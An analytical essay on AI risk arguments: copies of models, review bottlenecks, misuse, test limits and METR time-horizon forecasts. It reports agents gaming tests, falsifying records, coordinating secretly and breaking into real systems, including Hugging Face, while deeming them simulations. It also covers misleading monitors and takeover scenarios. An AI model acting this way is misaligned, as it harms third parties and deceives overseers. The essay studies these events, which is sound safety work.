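The number of copies depends on how much more computing power it takes to train a system than to run it. Karnofsky says that the central assumptions in Cotra's report would give an even larger number. But newer models that reason at length before answering can take a lot of computing power to run, which would lower the number. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing power as he assumed, the same resources would support 300,000 copies, still as many as the employees of a very large company. He also assumed that whoever trained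 the system could afford the same amount of computing again. A developer that had spent its whole budget on rented machines would have to raise more money first.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, a number that matches the size of the computing clusters he expects by about 2027. Each copy would work roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

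The port of Bun, a well-documented project, used only about 64 copies at once at its peak, far fewer than a calculation based on all the computing power behind a large model would give. But this was a single project, and Anthropic as a whole must run many more agents than that, so the figure doesn't refute the calculation.

At Anthropic's public prices, the port cost about $55,000 for each of the three person-years in Sumner's estimate. At that rough rate, 300 million years of work would cost $16.5 trillion, which no company could pay, and 30,000 years would cost $1.65 billion. A developer that owns its computers might pay less, while work less suited to agents than the port would cost more.

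Money is one limit on what these systems could do, and the time that physical processes take is another. In the keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan points out that the hard part of developing a medical treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Running more copies of a model would not make patients recover sooner. No amount of intelligence would help with some problems, such as forecasting the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow too quickly. Amodei also grants that the speed of the physical world may slow the millions of copies he describes.

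These limits are a strong reason to doubt promises of rapid cures. They protect less against harm, because breaking into a computer network or deceiving an official doesn't depend on slow steps such as clinical trials. Karnofsky argues that copies without bodies could recruit people to act for them, operate machines remotely and make money by trading. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation, with only the internet connecting them to Earth. People could try to switch off the servers, but he thinks the copies might by then have human allies renting other servers for them, or might make their existing servers appear to be doing normal work. He calls the details speculative.

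The scenario also depends on Karnofsky's explicit assumption that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", which he leaves to later essays to explain. His calculation therefore covers what the copies could do if they turned against people, but gives no evidence that they would. He relies on the same assumption in his reply to critics who expect rival companies' systems to keep one another in check. He says that a balance of power would not help if the systems all cooperated against humans, which is true, but the critics doubt that the systems would cooperate.

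His conclusion may not require so many copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a commentary by a self-described non-specialist, finds a takeover plausible without them. Karnofsky considers a world in which people deliberately run very few copies. A single system that escaped could then copy itself onto hacked or rented machines, and it would face few competing AI systems. In that case the danger depends much more on computer security than on how many copies a developer chooses to run.

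### More work than people can check

A company could run out of reviewers long before it ran 300 million copies. Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 30,000 person-years of work in one year, which is a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Suppose also that reviewing a piece of work takes 5% of the time a person would need to do it. The 5% is an assumption, chosen only to illustrate the problem. The laboratory would then need

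30,000 × 0.05 = 1,500

people who did nothing but review. It would need 300 if reviewing took 1% of the time, and 6,000 if it took 20%. Most of them would have to be skilled enough to do the work themselves, and those are the people a laboratory already finds hard to hire.

The true percentage varies with the kind of work. If Sumner worked ten hours a day during the port of Bun, he spent at most 110 hours on it, a little under 2% of the time he thought people would have needed. But he could rely on Bun's existing tests, and even so, some new bugs got through. Judgment tasks have no such tests. Checking whether a research plan is sound could take nearly as long as writing one, and sometimes the only way to find out is to carry out the plan.

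People can also approve work that merely looks right. Carlsmith mentions a system that was trained on human ratings to grasp objects. It learned to earn good ratings by moving its hand to where it looked to the rater as if it were holding the object. A system trained on approval learns whichever is easier, doing good work or producing work that only looks good. The difference is easy to spot and correct in a simple task like grasping, but it may be much harder to see in a year's worth of unfamiliar code or research.

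Using AI reviewers would reduce the number of people needed, and developers already do this, as Sumner did with Bun. A result from Hägele and colleagues suggests how much it can achieve. They averaged o4-mini's answers to the same science questions in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so a group of ten had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging answers is not quite the same as reviewing them, but extra copies of a model are probably good at catching a mistake that one copy happened to make and bad at catching one that they all share. An unintended aim that came from training would be in every copy. A laboratory could use a model from another company as the reviewer, which would help if that model didn't have the same fault.

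Reviewers can also read what a model writes while it works on a problem. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes called this a very nice safety property. Models were not very good at reasoning except in written English, so a person or another model could check the text for a plan nobody had asked for. She did not expect this to last. In about ten samples OpenAI had published from its first reasoning model, she already saw ungrammatical half-sentences and odd shorthand. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the text readable, and researchers are looking for more efficient ways for models to reason, such as passing themselves lists of numbers. Penalising suspicious-looking text could make the problem worse, because the model might learn to write innocent-looking text while still using it to work out something else.

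Narayanan objects to automated review for a different reason. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, he called automated peer review of research papers "a trap" because it would give AI systems control over the direction of research. He expects people to spend less time building things and more time evaluating them, and he thinks evaluation is very hard to automate. If he is right, there would be more human reviewers than there are now, but a laboratory short of 1,500 reviewers could not easily fill the gap with machines.

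### Obedient agents and bad owners

Thorstad's objection does not apply to human misuse, because the agents pursue an aim their owner gave them, not an unintended one. As in Kinniment's coup scenario, the owner has to persuade fewer people. Someone who wants to rob a bank through its computers needs people to find a way in, write the software, move the money and keep quiet for months, and any of them might make a mistake or go to the police. An agent that could do a year of skilled work could take over most of these jobs.

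Such an agent would not have to be good at everything. Carlsmith expects that specialised systems would often be safer than general ones, since a system that can do one kind of scientific research but cannot hack or manipulate people has fewer ways to gain power. But he points out that a single narrow skill, such as designing new viruses, can be enough to cause a disaster. Premise 3 can therefore be true for misuse even if premise 1 is false and agents never manage a year's work in most occupations.

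Defenders can use agents too. A bank can have its own agents search for the weaknesses that a thief's agents would look for, and it can start earlier because it has the source code and the thief usually doesn't. But defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find. A hospital may know about a weakness in its software for months and be unable to fix it without shutting down equipment that patients need. If agents help both sides find weaknesses faster, the advantage may go to whichever side can act first, which is often the attacker when the target is an old institution with a small budget.

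A company that sells access to a model can also watch for abuse and close a customer's account, which helps stop ordinary criminals. This safeguard fails if someone steals the model, and it isn't designed to stop the people who run the company or a government that controls it. Kinniment's would-be ruler would probably belong to one of those groups.

### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest reply to premise 3 in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and it bears on all four routes. They examine accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and argue that people reach quite different conclusions about how to reduce these risks if they stop thinking of AI as humanlike. They use "normal" to describe present AI, to forecast its future, and to recommend that people treat it as a tool they can and should control.

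Their argument depends on the difference between ability and power. An agent may know how to run a company, but it cannot run one until somebody gives it the bank account, the passwords and the authority to sign contracts. People can grant this access a little at a time, ask for a human signature on large payments and withdraw permission when something goes wrong. A long plan is then much less of a threat, because the agent keeps reaching steps that it cannot take alone. Large numbers of agents also matter less, since a million copies without money or machinery can do little more than give advice. If nobody can check an agent's work properly, a sensible firm keeps it away from decisions where a mistake would be disastrous.

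Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse can adapt. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give banks, hospitals and governments time to learn what attacks look like and prepare for them. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, which means making society better able to withstand an attack and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. They regard "superintelligent" AI, as most people imagine it, as an incoherent idea.

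Narayanan restated the view in July 2026 with a qualification. According to the transcript from AI as Normal Technology, he considers the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that build their own successors. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. The agents that worry Carlsmith would be general-purpose, work without people, and handle high-stakes decisions. Narayanan says that, for now, an agent can have two of these properties but not all three.

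He also thinks that few of the limits on what people can do are biological. Modern people would seem superintelligent to someone from the distant past because they have better tools and have learned more. AI is another such tool, so progress in AI makes people more capable. The race is therefore between people with AI and AI acting alone. AI as Normal Technology reports his belief that people can win this race, though he says winning will take policy and politics and is not guaranteed.

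Narayanan disagrees most sharply with many safety researchers about companies that AI systems own and run. Those researchers ask how to ensure that the AI in charge is aligned. He thinks a world in which machines hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government even if every machine were aligned. He believes people should refuse to create it, and he told his audience that accepting it as inevitable and hoping for alignment seemed to him "against safety, not for safety".

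Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have focused on their comparison of AI with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because its later effects could still be very unusual. The essay agrees with some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that if AI is abnormal, the West must be especially careful not to slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that even the industrial revolution is too modest a comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and it isn't obvious where they would move if machines replaced brains as well. The writer worries about having misunderstood Narayanan and Kapoor's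 view, and the worry is fair because Narayanan expects people to move into directing and evaluating AI.

Both criticisms are mainly about work and the economy. The argument about access has a weakness that matters more for premise 3, which Carlsmith identified years earlier with the example of a contractor called Bob. An employer can safely hire Bob even if he cares only about money, because the employer doesn't give him the company's bank details and the law discourages theft. But if Bob were a much better hacker, he could get into the company's bank account without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and they were much less capable than the agents in premise 1.

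Firms also have a commercial reason to give these agents broad access with little supervision. An agent that does a year of work needs access to files, tools and probably money for most of that year, and it is much less useful if a person must approve every step. Competitors that require fewer approvals will finish sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is why rules are needed, and that firms in medicine, aviation and banking already accept safeguards that slow them down. Their argument is strong for industries like these, where regulators exist and failures become public. It is weaker inside an AI laboratory, where the developer decides how much access to give its own agents and has the most to gain from giving them a lot.

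## Why the dangers could be hard to foresee

A developer deciding how much access to give an agent relies mostly on tests to predict what the agent will do with it. According to premise 4, tests on weaker systems will miss much of the harm that stronger ones could cause. Defenders of the premise often call the dangers "hard to foresee", which can mean three different things.

Researchers who say the dangers could be hard to foresee may mean that the kind of harm is unknown, so nobody can write a test for it. Or they may mean that the kind of harm is known but its timing is not. Researchers have written for years about AI speeding up AI research, yet Zvi reports that when METR investigated this at Anthropic, its own team had not expected the speed-up it found. Zvi had expected it, so foresight also depends on who is looking. Or they may mean that developers know which harm to look for, run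 a test, see nothing wrong and are mistaken. Better tests would help in this last case, but they would do little for someone who doesn't know what to test for.

### Tests run out

A test is a poor measure of a model that answers nearly every question correctly. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a 2020 test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise any further.

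METR's time horizon estimates become less precise when a model starts solving the longest tasks, because nothing in the data then limits how high its horizon might be. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. At that rate, one attempt at a year-long task would cost $100,000, and several new models would probably come out before the person finished.

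METR added longer tasks in November 2026, so testers can catch up. Until they do, developers have to make decisions using tests that no longer provide much information. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, notes that this had become true of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. The company kept its rating of that risk at "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

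Marcus thinks the problem is exaggerated. He points out that METR runs out of hard enough tasks only if a model has to succeed half the time, and that many tasks are still too hard for models that have to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. This answer is useful to a firm deciding whether to rely on an agent, but less useful to someone worried about harm, because an agent that could break into a hospital's network one time in five would be dangerous even though it would fail a test that required 80% success.

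### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) gave three estimates of the time horizon, each based on a different way of scoring the attempts that involved cheating.

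| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model can't do the tasks honestly, when it may only have found an easier way. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of work.

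Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the highest estimate at nearly seven working weeks. If horizons double every four months, a model at 11.3 hours would be about 30 months away from a year of work, and a model at 270 hours about 12 months away. The choice of scoring rule alone therefore changes the projected date by about a year and a half.

METR did not consider any of the three figures from its own test robust, so it relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This was probably right, since METR's November results put even the best models at about a week of human work.

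METR also found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had already told METR about cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and attempts to hide it, the company would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR said it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade the monitoring.

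On 26 June, the day METR published this assessment, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to an internal system they were already using to leave one another messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. So METR was partly right that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour, but detecting it did not prevent what happened in July.

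### What happened at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a secret string of text. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the permitted way, so many agents had an impossible task.

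The best account of what followed is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another on an unauthorised message board. By 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

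Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the test answers, but expected the scorer to reject any that they had obtained in a forbidden way. Early reports got this motive wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task.

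The agents also falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts examined. All the cases the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done.

Testing one agent at a time would have missed much of this behavior. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents persuaded others with little budget left to risk ruining their own tasks by running experiments that would produce information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they helped, but checking this was beyond the scope of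 the investigation.

Witkin had already criticised METR's tasks because none of them involves interacting with other agents. He quotes METR's comment that coordinating or competing with others probably makes a task harder, which suggests that the tests overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. At Hugging Face, however, the agents achieved more together than they would have alone, so in that case the omission made the tests understate what agents could do.

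Some details are uncertain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of what the agents were trying to do, which required much more interpretation.

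### Mistaking the real world for a test

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. A later search found a fourth, from January 2026. In every case, the model had been told to find a secret on a fictional target and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because the test environment had been set up wrongly.

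In the case with the most serious effects, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers in this case had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty set-up cannot be the whole explanation.

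Mythos 5 behaved badly in the real world while writing that it was in a simulation. The usual worry about tests is nearly the opposite, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, its reasoning described the situation as fake in some way.

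The evidence on Mythos 5 favours the view that a model concludes that everything is fake because this lets it carry on with its task. When Anthropic edited the record of the real incident to make the surroundings look more real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the record, were much more likely to recognise a real system. These results count against the more charitable view that newer models take harmful actions only when nobody can be hurt, and that the simulation makes them look worse than they are.

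The question is still open for the newer models, and more simulations may not settle it, because a model that decides it is in a simulation is correct. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when it was told that no outside observer would see its answers, which suggests that being watched affects how it answers.

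The model's reasoning could mislead a monitor too. Anthropic tested the automated monitor that reviews its agents' work afterwards, and found that it would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning had convinced it that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. In another incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had mentioned the harm in its reasoning. So the written reasoning that Barnes valued as a safety feature is useful evidence, but a monitor shouldn't assume it is true.

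### What people had predicted

Very little of this was new in kind. Years before these incidents, Carlsmith had written about power-seeking and Karnofsky about copies of a model working together. Anthropic says it found that its models tended to explain away inconvenient evidence and were willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task, and that its earlier reports had described milder forms of both failings. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. That was partly a failure to respond to a danger people could already see.

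The developers failed to predict how serious the incidents would be and which circumstances would produce them. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It was also slow to notice what had happened. The January breach came to light only in August, and the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents.

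Even with complete records, people misread the incidents at first. In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the cases did involve misalignment and that what the models had written did not justify such strong claims about what they believed.

There is also evidence against premise 4. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could test for it with a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI reported that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. These rewards were a warning sign that a developer could have looked for before July.

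The agents in these incidents also fell far short of the year of work that the systems in premise 1 can do. Anthropic's runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. The harm was limited too. For example, Mythos 5's software was available for about an hour. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January case tried eight times to give up. The Hugging Face agents did hide things, but only to get a better score on a test.

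The incidents therefore show that tests in 2026 missed dangers from that year's models. Premise 4 is about the gap between weaker and stronger systems, so the incidents support it only with a further argument. The best such argument is still that short tests don't contain the situations an agent meets months into a task. But greater ability has not always brought worse behaviour. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in some of Anthropic's comparisons, behaved considerably better than Mythos 5.

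### Dangers that nobody can describe

Suppose someone warns that agents able to do a year of work will cause great harm, but cannot say what the harm will be. Nobody can test for it, and insurers can't price it. Ten safe years would not refute the warning, since the harm might still come later and in another form. A developer could spend any amount on preventing it and never find out whether the spending had helped.

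This is a serious objection, but people can have evidence about the size of a harm without knowing what form it will take. A fire insurer can set a premium without knowing which house will burn down or what will start the fire. People can measure how many systems an AI agent can reach, how many copies are running and how long problems go unnoticed. The January breach went unnoticed for months, and hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within about a day. Both facts help people estimate how much damage an agent could do, whatever it tries next.

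The comparison with insurance is limited because insurers have records of thousands of earlier fires, while nobody has a record of agents that can do a year of work. Evidence about access can show that an agent with no internet connection and no money could do less damage than one with both, but not how likely a catastrophe is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This judgement about the size of the risk doesn't depend on one particular form of harm, but it would be hard to check, since a year without a catastrophe would fit either rating.

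The objection succeeds against a warning about wholly unknown harms with no other evidence behind it. It is much weaker against the claim that tests miss known kinds of harm, because people can check that claim. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a list of the incidents its tests lead it to expect, and a year later compare the list with what happened. If the lists turned out to be nearly complete even as agents took on longer work, premise 4 would lose much of its support. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, which would supply the record of what happened, but the comparison would also need a prediction made in advance.

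## How soon, if the measured trend continues

Premise 2, that within about five years developers will probably build systems that can do a year of human work, rests mainly on METR's record of time horizons. To get a date from that record, researchers need a starting horizon and a doubling time, and they must assume that the doubling will continue. They know the starting horizon roughly, but they disagree by a factor of two about the doubling time and more widely about how long the doubling can last.

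### From seven months to 3.6

METR published its first set of time horizons in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued unchanged, the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Kwa still defended both results in his note for METR the following January. METR had also suggested that growth may have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but according to the commentary *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported this.

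The faster pace has since continued. Faisal, citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. A horizon that doubles every seven months becomes about 3.3 times as long in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months becomes about ten times as long. The values below come from Lee, except the last, which is the work week reported by Faisal, counted here as 40 hours.

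| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best models in METR's update | November 2026 | about 40 hours |

OpenAI's o1 was the company's first model that reasons at length before answering. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. Between o1 and the November update, it grew sixtyfold in 23 months, doubling every 3.9 months. These doubling times are imprecise because the figures are rounded and METR changed its tasks along the way, but growth does seem to have sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived.

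Any single value in the series is very uncertain. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about two and a half months before Opus 4.6, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In April 2026 Lee thought the recent acceleration might be a statistical accident, because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. The November update added tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued on checkable tasks, which makes an accident less likely.

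The human times are a weaker part of the measurement. After the January revision METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that if METR's estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, examined how much such errors matter. It allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that only one or two people had tried, and tasks whose times were guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by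 28% to 47%.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for an ordinary professional, and the true growth has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

### The projection

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a 2,000-hour horizon is

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(2,000 ÷ current horizon in hours)

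The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Five doublings from 40 hours give 1,280 hours and six give 2,560, so reaching 2,000 hours takes about 5.6 doublings.

The 40-hour start has some support from a different method. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities and arrived at 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models. For 80% success, Naam reads about 4 hours off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Counting from the month in which METR published each result gives these dates:

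| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | 5.6 | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| 4 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 9.0 | 32 months (early 2029) | 63 months (mid-2031) |

All four dates fall within five years of November 2026. To meet the earliest, the best models would need about as many doublings as they have gone through since o1, in slightly less time.

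The date depends less on the starting horizon than on the doubling time. If the true starting horizon were 2.3 times lower than 40 hours, the wait would grow by 1.2 doublings, which is about four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and eight if it doubles every seven. Choosing between those two doubling times moves the date by more than a year and a half. The 50% horizon would take more than five years to reach a year of work only if the doubling time averaged more than 10.6 months, about three times the recent figure.

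That margin shrinks quickly if the tests overstate what the models can do. Naam estimates from OpenAI's workplace data that models can do 16-minute tasks with 80% success. A year of work is almost 13 doublings from there, so the doubling time would have to stay below 4.7 months for models to reach it in five years.

So far, people who extended METR's long-run trend have mostly underestimated progress. When Ajeya Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, that trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her central guess to 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, she wrote in her Planned Obsolescence post, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By November the best models were near the top of her range. The horizon now has to double only twice more to reach the month-long tasks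 that Kwa and his colleagues projected for 2030. That would happen in mid-2027 at the recent pace and early 2028 at the long-run pace.

This record is a reason to take the faster doubling time seriously, but it covers less than two years, and a trend that has exceeded forecasts can still stop.

### Why the doublings might get shorter

Kwa thinks there is a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI as capable as people in every area would keep up with them on tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such a system, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

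There is also a plausible reason why each doubling of task length could be easier than the one before. To finish a task that takes a month, an agent has to notice its own mistakes, keep usable notes and return to the plan after a setback. An agent that does this well for a month may need few new skills to do it for two, whereas going from one minute to two might require knowledge the model lacks.

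The effect on the date depends heavily on how far away the goal is. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less or 10% more time than its predecessor:

| Each doubling compared with the one before | 2,000 hours (5.6 doublings) | 1.3 million hours (15 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 16 months | 29 months |
| The same | 20 months | 54 months |
| 10% longer | 26 months | 114 months |

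The difference is less than a year for AI systems that can do a year of work, but seven years for a goal 15 doublings away. In the row where each doubling takes less time than the last, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 36 months in total.

The AI Futures Project's model of AI timelines includes a number for how the difficulty changes from one doubling to the next. Kwa says that changing this number alone can move the first "automated coder", roughly an AI that could take over all the programming at an AI company, from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value. The table suggests that the same uncertainty affects a forecast for a 2,000-hour horizon far less, provided that the change from one doubling to the next is gradual.

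The infinite-horizon argument doesn't predict when the bend would come, which could be at 100 hours or at 100,000. The measurements so far are consistent with a bend that has already begun, but equally consistent with a single switch from one steady pace to another when developers learned to train reasoning models.

Anthropic's internal data are relevant here, though they measure something else. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a METR investigation that found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, though he grants that the public models alone fit that pattern.

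METR was more guarded, warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look like a bigger change than it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check either reading.

### Why they might get longer

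*METR Time Horizons* accepts that time horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year but expects this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the slowdown to the share of computing power that companies devote to reinforcement learning.

A company can rapidly increase the computation it uses for reinforcement learning without greatly increasing its total only while reinforcement learning is a small share of training. For example, if reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training computation, multiplying that part by 50 raises the total by only about half. Once it takes up half the total, multiplying it by 50 again would make the total more than 25 times as large. From then on, the company has to find more efficient methods or buy more computers, and it can't keep buying computers faster than its customers and investors will pay for them.

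OpenAI's figures support the first half of this argument. The company published a measure of how well its models predict text they have not seen, which reflects the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, although almost three years separate them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, when time horizons grew faster, must therefore have come from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

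The same figures weaken the prediction that growth is about to slow. Zvi notes that the first stage began to improve again with GPT-5.3, that GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, and that an unreleased model is even further ahead. So this stage may be becoming a second source of progress just as the other becomes expensive. The evidence is not firm, because OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the graph.

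METR also looked for obstacles to progress during its work at Anthropic. According to Infobae, it saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would slow progress much over the next 12 months. METR added that it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the investigation. The conclusion also covers only 12 months, while the fastest projection needs 20.

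A return to the old pace would delay the date only modestly unless it happened immediately. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in early 2029 instead of mid-2028, because only about two of the 5.6 doublings would be left when growth slowed. Progress would have to slow much more than this, and soon, to push the date well into the 2030s.

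### Half-lives

If the best models reach a 2,000-hour horizon at 50% success in 2028, they would still fail half of the year-long tasks people gave them. Marcus objects to the 50% bar for this reason and points out that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success.

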